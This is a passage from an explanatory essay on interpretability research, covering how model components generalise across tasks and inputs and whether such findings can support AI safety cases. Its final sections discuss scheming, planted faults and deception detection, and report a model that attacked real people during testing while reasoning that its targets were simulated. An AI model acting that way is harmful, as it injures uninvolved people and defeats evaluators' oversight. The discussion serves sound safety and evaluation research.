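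In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they calculated the average difference between the model's early activations under the two instructions, and added it to a run whose text still asked about fact 1. This let them test the effect of changing the instruction without changing the text. Both models switched to the answer for fact 2 on all 512 texts where the two answers differ, and kept the right answer on the 512 where the answers are the same. Random changes to the same activations never altered an answer.

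The researchers then looked at two attention heads in later layers, H2 and H3. To find out which facts a head responds to, they compared its output with each fact present and absent, then calculated each fact's share of the total response. After the switch, the share of fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points in H2 and 97 points in H3 in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. The heads now responded mostly to a different fact, although the text and the model's weights had not changed. Most other heads in the later layers shifted in the same direction. A study of overlap would have found the same heads involved before and after the switch.

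Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the connection between the two heads had changed. They made small changes to H2's output, recorded what happened to H3, and used the results to build a response map, a grid of numbers that converts a change in H2 into a predicted change in H3. They made one map before the switch and one after. Then they replaced H2's output with its output from a text in which one fact was different, and used the maps to predict the effect on H3.

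If the relation between the heads were the same in both tasks, the average of the two maps should predict about as well as the map for the current task. In Gemma, the squared error was 53.6% lower with the current task's map than with the average. In Qwen it was only 5.0% lower, so the evidence that the relation changed is much weaker in Qwen. The researchers also made both maps from the same text they used for the prediction, so it is unclear whether the maps would work on new text.

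The heads may still have kept the same function. A head's weights are fixed, so it always turns the same inputs into the same outputs, but a small change in input can have a larger effect at some points than at others. For example, if *y* = *x*², a small increase in *x* has three times the effect near *x* = 3 as near *x* = 1. We could therefore say that H3 has one job, to carry whichever fact is needed, and that the switch changed only which fact that is. A contextualist would say that H3 carries fact 1 in one task and fact 2 in the other.

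These descriptions agree about everything Mohapatra and Bassett observed. But their results rule out a description that leaves out the task, such as "H3 carries fact 1", which someone could easily have inferred from experiments with the first instruction alone.

A similar problem arises in the brain. Burnston notes on iCog that if brain area MT sometimes signals motion and sometimes depth, other regions must treat its signals differently in the two cases. Mohapatra and Bassett found a version of this in language models. In their logic puzzle experiment, how strongly a later attention head responded to the same change depended on the context.

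### Parts shared across wordings, symbols and languages

Some parts of a model behave alike in contexts that look very different. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared giving a model a task through an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with giving it the same task through a series of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They converted the output of each attention head into word scores, as the model does with its final activations, and looked at the ten highest-scoring words. For some heads, these words describe the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name capitals, or "opposite" and "reverse" when it is to find antonyms.

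Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. On average, 73% of the heads they found for a task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were shared between instructions and examples. The definition is lenient, since a head qualifies if just one of its ten words fits the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. But the researchers also averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled the averages up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't mention any task.

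The model then gave the capital more often, and outputs from instructions worked about as well as outputs from examples. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. The swap therefore distinguished doing the same task from merely using some of the same heads.

The top word for head 25 in layer 16 is "cities" when the task is to name a capital, with either style of prompt, and "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. All these prompts share the same component, but judged by its output, the head does one job for both styles of prompt about capitals and a different job for prompts about products.

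Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, started with inputs less like ordinary language. They gave the model Pythia-410M long rows of the letters B and C, and found eight attention heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the number of each letter. They then gave it sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Disabling the eight heads lowered accuracy on these questions by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads evidently matter for both kinds of prompt, but the researchers didn't insert activations from the rows of letters into the runs on reports, so we don't know whether the heads carry the same information in both.

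In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described two cases of reuse in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features of the kind mentioned above. One feature responds when the model has to add a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It is active for 36 + 59. It is also active in a list of references that contains nothing resembling a sum, just before the year of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

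The other case involves languages. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, some of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with features specific to that language. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym". They had found both sets with English prompts, but the model answered the French question with a French synonym. This is strong evidence that the features do the same job in both languages, because a swap that just carried over an English answer would have produced an English word.

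### A test stronger than overlap

Overlap alone can't distinguish a shared function from shared equipment. We have much better evidence that a part does the same job in two tasks if it passes three tests:

1. Sensitivity: the same kinds of changes to the input alter the part's activation in both tasks, and the same kinds leave it alone.
2. Effect: the same change to the part's activation has the same effect on later parts, and through them on the answer, in both tasks.
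3. Swapping: when we insert the part's activation from one task into a run on the other, the model gives the answer that the supposed function predicts.

The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium pass the test of effect but fail the test of sensitivity. Once someone forces their attention, they have much the same effect on the mover heads in both tasks. But they respond to a repeated name in the ring text, while in the pencil text they attend to colours that have not been repeated.

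Swapping applies the causal abstraction view's standard of interchangeability to two tasks instead of one. The swap suggested earlier for head 15.14, from the pencil text to the ring text, could succeed even if the head selects words differently in the two tasks, because any part near the end of a model that promotes "blue" will do so in whatever text we insert its output. A better swap is one where the predicted answer differs from the ordinary answers in both runs, as with the French synonym. We also need a comparison with a task where the swap shouldn't work, like the one about currencies.

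A failed swap is harder to interpret. If the inhibition heads mark a word by its position in the text, the signal for "ignore the fourth word" could point to the wrong word in a text of a different length, even though the heads do the same job in both. Before concluding that the functions differ, an experimenter should line up the word positions in the two texts and repeat the swap.

The table applies the tests to the cases above.

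| Part, and the tasks compared | Sensitivity | Effect | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover heads, ring and pencil texts | Partly: both respond to inhibition, but the content gatherers steer them only on the pencil text | Same | Not tried between the tasks |
| Lexical task heads, instructions and examples | Same | Similar | Works |
| Lexical task heads, capitals and currencies | Different | Different | Fails |
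| H2 and H3 in Gemma, fact 1 and fact 2 | Different | Different | Not tried between the tasks |
| "Opposite" features, English and French | Same | Same | Works |

The verdicts still depend on how we describe the function. Head 25 in layer 16 fails the test of sensitivity if its function is to signal that the answer is a city, but it may pass if its function is to signal what kind of thing the answer is, since "cities" and "companies" are both correct for their tasks. We could test this broader description, which predicts that the head's top words will include something like "rivers" if we ask the model to name the longest river in Egypt.

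## Explanations that hold on some inputs and fail on others

A part of a network that does the same job in two tasks may still fail to do it on unusual inputs in either task. Researchers can test an explanation of a network on only some of its possible inputs, so we need to know what we can infer about the rest from a successful test.

### Three strengths of claim

A claim about how a network works is distribution-relative if the evidence supports it only for inputs from a stated set or probability distribution. With interchange interventions, a precise claim has to state the algorithm, which of its variables match which parts of the network, and which inputs can serve as base and source.

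| Claim | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| True on average over a distribution *D* | For a base and source drawn at random from *D*, the algorithm predicts the output after the swap with probability at least 1 − ε | A failure rate above ε |
| True for every input in a set *S* | The prediction is right for every base and source in *S* | One failed swap between members of *S* |
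| True for all possible inputs | The prediction is right for every base and source the network can take | One failed swap anywhere |

Each claim follows from the one below it, provided that *D* produces only inputs from *S*. The reverse is true only in a special case. If *S* is finite, *D* can produce every pair of inputs in it, and the exact interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over *D* is 100%, then no swap within *S* can fail. But researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample. If 300 random swaps all succeed, we can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one.

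Most published scores are averages. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, defines a circuit's faithfulness as how closely its behaviour matches the full model's, averaged over a dataset. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) argues for also looking at the worst cases, and does so for three published circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites it for the finding that the circuit for sentences like the ring text can fail systematically on harmless inputs.

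A claim about every input in a large set usually needs a proof. *Certified Circuits* (2026) mentions a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses software for verifying neural networks to guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to an input.

Papers don't always make clear how strong a claim they intend. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them more strongly than the evidence supports. A common pattern was generalising from a single distribution.

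### A rare region of complete failure

The hand-built network that compares two pairs of items is small enough for us to work out exactly where its explanation fails. Its output is

y = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the distances within the first and second pair, and y = 0 means "same relation". With inputs of 0 and 1, the algorithm predicts the result of every swap.

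Now suppose the inputs can be any real numbers and *a* is the larger distance. The network answers "different relations" when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.99(*a* + *b*), which happens when *b*/*a* is below 1/199. That is correct if *b* is zero, because then one pair matches and the other doesn't. But if *b* is above zero and the ratio is still below 1/199, both pairs differ, so the network should answer "same relation" and gets it wrong.

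| *a* | *b* | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Different | Different |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | Different | Same |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | Same | Same |
| 199 | 1 | 0 | Same | Same |
| 200 | 1 | 0.01 | Different | Same |

The algorithm is therefore correct for every input made up of whole numbers from 0 to 199. Any two different numbers in this range are between 1 and 199 apart, so a nonzero distance is never less than 1/199 of another. Swaps can't fail either, because they only recombine these distances. This argument covers all 1.6 billion inputs without testing any of them. The claim becomes false if we also allow the number 200, so the same network, with the same weights, implements the algorithm on one set of inputs but not on a slightly larger one.

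An average can hide this failure almost completely. Suppose each pair matches half the time, and otherwise consists of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The IIA for B₁, the variable for whether the first pair matches, is then about 99.8%. But the network is wrong on every input whose first two numbers are at least 0.2 apart and whose last two differ by less than 0.001 without being equal. Every swap between two such inputs also fails, so the IIA on this set is 0%. Such an input comes up about once in 3,000 draws. A test of 1,000 random swaps from the whole distribution would have almost a one in five chance of finding no failures.

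A badly chosen distribution can also make a useless explanation look perfect. If we drew all four numbers at random between 0 and 1, two of them would almost never be equal, so "same relation" would almost always be correct. A network that ignored its inputs and always gave that answer would have an IIA of 100%, slightly higher than the 99.3% for the network that compares them.

Which activations count as the same also depends on the inputs. The values (1, 0) and (150, 0) of the neurons h₁ and h₂ both represent "the first two items differ". When the inputs are whole numbers up to 199, replacing one with the other never changes the output, so by the causal abstraction standard they are two realizers of one value. But when the last two inputs are 0.6 apart, the network outputs "same relation" with (1, 0) and "different relations" with (150, 0), so the two activations are not interchangeable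 if such inputs are allowed.

On every input, the network answers "same relation" exactly when the smaller distance is at least 1/199 of the larger. We could say that the network follows this rule perfectly, or that it compares pairs and sometimes makes mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case. On their account, a network strictly implements only the algorithm that fits it exactly, but a simpler one that fits less well may explain more. The simpler algorithm may predict better in general, or the larger system may tend to correct the exceptions as errors. They add that we can describe an internal state as *wrong* about something only if we prefer the less accurate algorithm, since under the exact rule the network never errs. The exact rule is more useful, though, to someone who needs to know when the network will give a wrong answer.

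### Patterns that changed with the data

Researchers have found the same problem in trained models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied what individual neurons in the language model BERT respond to by reading the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the answer depended on where the sentences came from.

| Source | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
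|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Reports of events that begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have had good reason to call this a neuron for songs. Other neurons also responded to different patterns in different texts, and the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four collections. They found patterns about as often for random directions in activation space, which mix all the neurons arbitrarily (82% of the time, compared with 80% for neurons). In random sets of ten sentences, two people agreed that there was a pattern only 14% of the time.

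Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often near neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbours at the far end differ from one collection to another. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns.

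The researchers distinguish concepts that a direction tracks everywhere from "dataset-level" concepts, which it tracks only in the region where one dataset lies. They looked for words that became steadily more common or steadily rarer as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions seem to have a meaning that holds across all four.

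These results concern what activates a neuron, but nobody intervened on the neurons to see what they affect. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put simplified parts back into a model and ran it. They trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to attend to the most recent one that is still open. They simplified the activations that determine where the model attends, using 1,000 training sequences to decide what to keep.

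With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplified activations seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases.

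Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the bracket with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. An explanation that fits the training data can therefore make a model look less or more reliable on new inputs than it is.

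The same thing happened with models trained to complete Java code. When the researchers simplified one attention head that helps copy earlier words, the model kept its original prediction for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in languages it had not seen in training. A shift in the inputs matters only if it affects something the explanation left out. The researchers found no clear difference for deeper nesting within Java, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

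Friedman and colleagues point to a parallel in neuroscience. For a long time, researchers studied the retina with simple images of bars and grids. They could not have discovered with those images that some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

### Circuits for variants of one task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task also explains other versions. The researchers varied tasks without changing what counts as a correct answer, for example by adding a third person to sentences like the ring text or changing their structure. They found a circuit for each version separately and tested it on the others. In 86 of 136 pairs of versions, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version. In these cases, one mechanism may include the other, or the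 two may be different but share some parts. In other pairs, neither circuit worked on the other version, which is stronger evidence that the model solves the two versions differently.

Finding different circuits on different inputs is weaker evidence that a model has switched algorithms than finding that a circuit fails to transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the words in the prompts were, and the discovery methods returned circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation. According to *Certified Circuits*, even replacing some examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. So a researcher who finds a new circuit on new inputs should test the old circuit on those inputs before concluding that the model has switched algorithms.

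An explanation can also fail to carry over to another network on the same inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. For every set of hidden units, the researchers computed how often swapping those units' values carried this information over. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in one.

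### Finding the inputs that an explanation fits

An IIA of 75% could mean that an algorithm fits every kind of input moderately well, or that it fits some perfectly and others not at all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to find out which:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap reflects on the explanation and not on the model's ability.
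2. Propose an algorithm, and match its variables to parts of the model with a method such as distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. For each pair of inputs, swap activations in both directions. The two inputs are interchange-consistent if, for every variable, the algorithm correctly predicts both results.
4. Treat the inputs as points in a graph, and draw a line between any two that are interchange-consistent.
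5. Look for large groups of points in which nearly all are connected. Each group is a "bucket" of inputs that the algorithm explains well.
6. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

If every two inputs in a group are connected, the group is called a clique, and the algorithm holds for it without exception. Finding the largest clique in a big graph can take impractically long, so the researchers approximate it. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keep adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected, as long as at least 98% of the possible connections are present. They save the largest group, remove it from the graph and search again.

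The first test used GPT-2 Small, trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple facts about a row of symbols. The explanation being tested, that a certain part of layer 7 stores the final answer, was deliberately too crude. Its IIA was about 78%. The graph split the inputs into two buckets by whether "P and Q" is true. IIA was high within each bucket and low between them.

The likely reason is that this part stores only R. The crude explanation works when "P and Q" is false, because the answer is then R, but when "P and Q" is true, the answer is yes regardless of R. If a swap changes only R, the prediction should be right whenever the base and source have the same value for "P and Q", and half the time when they don't. With P, Q and R each true half the time, the prediction should be right for 13 swaps in 16, or 81%, which is close to the observed score.

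The researchers then added "P and Q" to the algorithm as its own variable. They found a part that carries it almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure to separate P from Q. They started with the answer alone and worked back to the whole algorithm. The procedure also let them rule out "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answers as the algorithm they found.

The other two experiments used larger models that the researchers had not trained themselves.

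| Model and hypothesis | Interchange-consistent pairs | Where the hypothesis works |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, told who filled which of ten containers, finds the right person by the position of the statement | 24% | Questions about the first three statements or the last |
| A certain part of Llama-3.1-8B stores the language that people in a city speak | About 10% | Among English-speaking cities, and among Spanish-speaking cities |

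In Gemma, a rule based only on the statement's position picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's activations reached 98%. This is good evidence that the hypothesis is true of some inputs, because swaps between the first and last statements, for example, should change the answer and usually do.

The result for Llama is much weaker than it looks. IIA was about 98% within each of the two language buckets, compared with 14.3% overall. But if we swap the language of one English-speaking city into another, the algorithm predicts that the model will still answer "English", so a part that had no effect on the answer would pass this test just as well. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the part they tested does not represent language in general, and the bucket results give little reason to think it represents English or Spanish either.

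A search for inputs with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is likely to find sets where the algorithm predicts that the intervention will change nothing. A set supports an explanation only if the variable takes different values within it and those differences affect the answer. IIA should also be measured on new inputs, because the original ones were selected for their high IIA.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

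When an algorithm doesn't fit some inputs, we can look for another algorithm that fits them instead of dropping them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) did this with GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. For any layer, they considered several accounts of what the model has done so far. It may still store X, Y and Z separately, or it may have added only two of them.

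In the first four layers, the model stores the three numbers, X, Y and Z, separately. By layer 11 it has finished the sum. In between, every account of a partly finished sum is only partly accurate. The most accurate is that the model has added X and Y, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but can't use Z, which comes later. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't move from one stage to the next all at once, and that at a given layer it may be further along with some sums than with others.

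They therefore define a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into separate sets and uses a different algorithm for each. Inputs that no algorithm fits well go to a "trivial model", which assumes only that the network somehow stores the complete sum. The trivial model is always right, but it does not explain how the network adds. To build a combination, they choose a minimum IIA, find the algorithm that can cover the most inputs at that level, assign it those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

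This makes it possible to measure a trade-off between faithfulness (IIA) and what the paper calls strength, the share of inputs assigned a non-trivial algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. If one non-trivial algorithm is used for every input, strength is full but many predictions will be wrong.

When the required IIA was 90% or more, combinations of algorithms generally covered more inputs than any single algorithm. The clearest figures come from a second task with only 64 possible inputs, which was to work out whether statements such as "not (X and not Y)" are true. At a required IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs.

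Some of this gain was inevitable. The procedure starts with the best single algorithm and adds others, so a combination can't cover less. With enough candidates, some would fit a few leftover inputs by luck. The procedure also returns a list of inputs for each algorithm, but no rule for which list an input belongs on. We would need such a rule to predict what the network does with numbers above 10.

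### Whether local explanations add up to a global one

Suppose researchers have divided all of a network's possible inputs into sets and have a correct explanation for each set. Whether they have explained the whole network depends first on what the explanations claim. If each claim is about one input at a time, such as "this circuit gives the same answer as the full model", covering every input is enough. But a claim about swaps concerns pairs of inputs, and the explanations may leave out most pairs because the two inputs are in different sets. If we divide 1,000 inputs into ten sets of 100, only about 10% of the possible swaps are between inputs in the same set.

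The missing pairs matter in the pair-comparing network, for example with the inputs *p* = (0, 1, 0, 1), *q* = (0, 100, 0, 100) and *r* = (0, 10,000, 0, 10,000). In each input, the numbers in both pairs differ, and the network correctly answers "same relation". All swaps between *p* and *q* succeed, because distances of 1 and 100 are close enough for the network. All swaps between *q* and *r* succeed for the same reason. But if we insert the first distance from *r* into a run on *p*, the network compares 10,000 with 1 and gives the wrong answer.

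So the algorithm holds on {*p*, *q*} and on {*q*, *r*} but not on {*p*, *q*, *r*}, even though the two sets overlap, together include all three inputs, and use the same algorithm and matching. Local explanations of this kind can be joined only if every pair of inputs is in at least one of the sets. If we also replace several variables at once from different sources, every combination of a base and that many sources has to be in one of the sets.

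When the local explanations use *different* algorithms, we also need to know how the network comes to use one or the other. At the extreme, we could give each input its own explanation. These would cover every input but only record what the network did, like the codebook that can match any algorithm to any network. Li, Tan and colleagues avoided this with GPT-2 Small because they could identify that their two buckets differed in whether "P and Q" is true. They then found a part of the model that carries this information, and one algorithm was enough for all the inputs.

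If two local explanations make exact claims about the same intervention on the same input but predict different outputs, at least one is wrong, because the network has only one output. Explanations that only claim to be accurate on average don't have to agree on every input. An explanation that is right on 95% of its inputs could be wrong on every input it shares with another, if those are no more than 5% of its inputs. Two explanations with high IIA can therefore contradict each other on every input they share, so researchers who want to combine them should measure IIA on the shared inputs separately.

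Explanations may also use different scales or names for the same thing, as when one person reads 5 volts as 1 and another reads it as 0. We can usually translate one into the other where they overlap. But with three or more explanations, the translations may not be consistent with each other. For example, a network might store the hours of a clock around a circle, as networks for modular addition do. We can describe it as storing a single quantity that rises steadily on the hours from 12 to 4, and likewise from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 12.

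If we adjust the scales to agree at 4 o'clock and at 8 o'clock, the quantity runs from 0 to 4, then from 4 to 8, then from 8 to 12. 12 o'clock then has the value 0 in one explanation and 12 in another. We can make any two neighbouring explanations agree where they meet, but not all three at once. No single steadily rising quantity can represent the whole clock, so a correct global explanation has to use a point on a circle instead, which takes two coordinates to describe. A branch of mathematics called sheaf theory studies when local descriptions can be joined.

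## Whether claims tied to a distribution can support a safety argument

An explanation that holds only on some inputs can still be evidence that a model is safe, as long as those inputs are similar enough to the ones the model will receive in use. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. AI researchers began to adopt the idea in earnest around 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which a safety case argues that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way", so a safety case always concerns a particular use.

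### The premises of the argument

Suppose a bank wants a language model to write code for its payment system, and needs to be confident that the model won't plant security flaws on purpose. Researchers have studied the model and reached an explanation: its code depends on the request and on what it has learned about programming, and no part of it works out whether a flaw would go unnoticed. A safety argument that rests on this explanation could go as follows:

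1. On the inputs that researchers tested, the explanation correctly predicts the model's outputs and the effects of interventions.
2. *Transfer premise:* the explanation is also correct for the inputs that the model will receive in use, except at some stated rate of failure.
3. A model that works as the explanation describes does not plant flaws on purpose.
4. Where the explanation fails, the resulting harm is rare or small enough to accept.
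5. Therefore, the model's risk in this use is acceptably low.

Experiments can show that the explanation fits the tested inputs, and the content of the explanation determines whether it is compatible with planted flaws. The bank and its regulators decide how much harm to accept. Only the transfer premise connects the experiments to the payment system. It usually has the weakest support because the experiments establish an average over one distribution and the premise is about another. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the premise may have to cover every input the model could receive.

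Behavioural tests need a transfer premise too. Google DeepMind has argued that one of its models can't scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, because it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) wrote three "counter-cases" against important parts of this argument. One counter-case is that the tests measured behaviour in specific tasks, while the safety claim is that the model lacks certain internal capabilities. It was also unclear what system the tests covered, since a model in use may have extra tools and a long record of earlier work. The reviewers hold that behavioural tests of a model whose workings are unknown can't by themselves justify deploying it when the stakes are high.

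Interpretability examines the inside of the model directly, but researchers still have to run the model on particular inputs to observe its activations. A safety argument based on interpretability therefore still depends on the transfer premise, which says that findings from the tested inputs also hold for the inputs the model receives in use.

### How far 10,000 clean tests go

Suppose researchers draw 10,000 independent inputs from a test distribution and the explanation is right every time. If its true failure rate on that distribution were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*.

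In use, some inputs will be more common than they were in testing. Suppose that none is more than 100 times as likely. To get the failure rate in use, we add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the explanation fails. Each is at most 100 times its probability in testing, so the total is too:

failure rate in use ≤ 100 × failure rate in testing ≤ 100 × 0.03% = 3%

The rate reaches 3% only if the inputs that became 100 times as common are the ones on which the explanation fails. That would be bad luck in an ordinary change of circumstances, but an attacker who looks for such inputs will cause it deliberately.

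The calculation breaks down for inputs that testing could never have produced. Their probability in testing is zero, so multiplying it by any factor cannot account for them. The explanation could fail on all of them without affecting the test result.

| How use differs from testing | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.03% |
| No input is more than 10 times as likely | 0.3% |
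| No input is more than 100 times as likely | 3% |
| The same, but up to 1% of inputs are ones that testing could never produce | 4% |
| An unknown share of inputs are ones that testing could never produce | None |

Even the smallest of these figures may be too large. If the bank's model handles a million requests, a failure rate of 0.03% allows 300 failures. If inputs can be 100 times as likely in use as in testing, researchers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to bound the failure rate in use at one in a million.

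The figure of 100 is also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for long texts. Suppose a text has 20 independent characteristics, such as its language or the mention of a password, each only one and a half times as common in use as in testing. The text is then about 3,300 times as likely in use as in testing. The ratio for the whole set of inputs on which the explanation fails may be much lower, because most characteristics probably don't affect whether it fails. But researchers need some reason to think so, and they can't simply take it from the explanation whose reliability is in question.

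Interchange interventions need still more tests because each swap uses two inputs. If the base and the source can each be 100 times as likely in use as in testing, a pair can be 10,000 times as likely, which raises the 0.03% bound to 300% and so rules nothing out. The swaps must also be independent. Ten thousand swaps among the same 200 inputs provide less evidence than 10,000 swaps that each use two new inputs.

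The same arithmetic applies to tests that don't examine the model's internals. If researchers check 10,000 pieces of code written by the model and find no planted flaw, they can put the rate of planted flaws they are able to recognise below 0.03% on that distribution, without explaining how the model works. An explanation strengthens the safety argument only if it adds to this evidence, for example by revealing a mechanism in the model that no test has triggered.

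### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A few good experiments can establish that a model has a mechanism for planting flaws, because the claim is true if the mechanism operates on some inputs. A difference between testing and use hardly weakens this claim, since a mechanism that operated during a test exists even if the inputs that trigger it turn out to be rare. The claim that a model has no such mechanism covers all the inputs that matter, so one input that nobody tried can make it false.

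In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in what a model takes to be a simulation gives us much less reason to expect the same outside one.

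It is also hard to show that something is absent from a model's insides, because researchers examine only some of its parts as well as only some inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Or a team might inspect the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and miss one that contributes to deception but has a harmless description. The review recommends wording such as "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with the top 10% of scores, instead of "no deception circuit exists".

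Barez and colleagues also warn that the second network, which supplies these features, may reach the same results as the model by a different algorithm, so a mechanism missing from the second network could still be present in the model. Even thorough work on small problems can leave things out. The review describes how one team of researchers explained how neural networks perform operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete.

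A search that finds nothing is evidence, and we can estimate how much. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism. If their search would find it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

To measure how often a search for harmful mechanisms succeeds, researchers need models that they know contain one, which usually means planting it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an exercise at the company in which one team secretly gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted fault may have a different mechanism from one that arises by itself in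 training. If so, a success rate measured on planted faults is poor evidence about the others, just as samples of green jadeite are poor evidence about nephrite.

### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics argue from multiple realizability itself. There is evidence that one harmful behaviour can have many internal forms in the same model, including some that tools for reading activations fail to flag. If so, learning to recognise one form lets researchers rule out only that form. These sceptics conclude that the whole project of predicting a model's behaviour from its causal parts is flawed, and they expect the problem to get worse as models grow.

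This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which suggests only that any list of known forms will be incomplete. The forms may still have something in common. Each must affect the model's code to plant a flaw, so researchers could look for shared effects instead of a particular pattern of activity. On the causal abstraction view, shared effects are part of what makes them forms of one behaviour. But researchers identify these effects by intervening on inputs where the behaviour occurs, and they have no such inputs for a harm that no one has yet observed.

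Other doubts would remain even if a model could produce each behaviour in only one way. Nobody knows how much of a model researchers must understand, whether 90% or 99.99%, before a search that finds no deception should convince us that there is none. Models seem to contain many half-learned rules for special cases as well as some tidy mechanisms, and deception might depend on those rules too. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their explanations against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways that their tools can't interpret.

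Interpretability researchers who raise these doubts usually want the field to continue. They object to the double standard of rejecting behavioural tests because a deceptive model could pass them, while treating comparable gaps in interpretability as details to fix later. They expect interpretability to be better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that one is safe.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 blog post, argues more radically that large AI systems are like ecosystems, whose behaviour often can't be predicted by any shortcut. The most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there. Simplified models of the system can make reliable predictions, but only limited ones. For example, an ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species a forest will contain, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. If AI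 systems are like this, a detailed account of a model's circuits won't give much support to the transfer premise.

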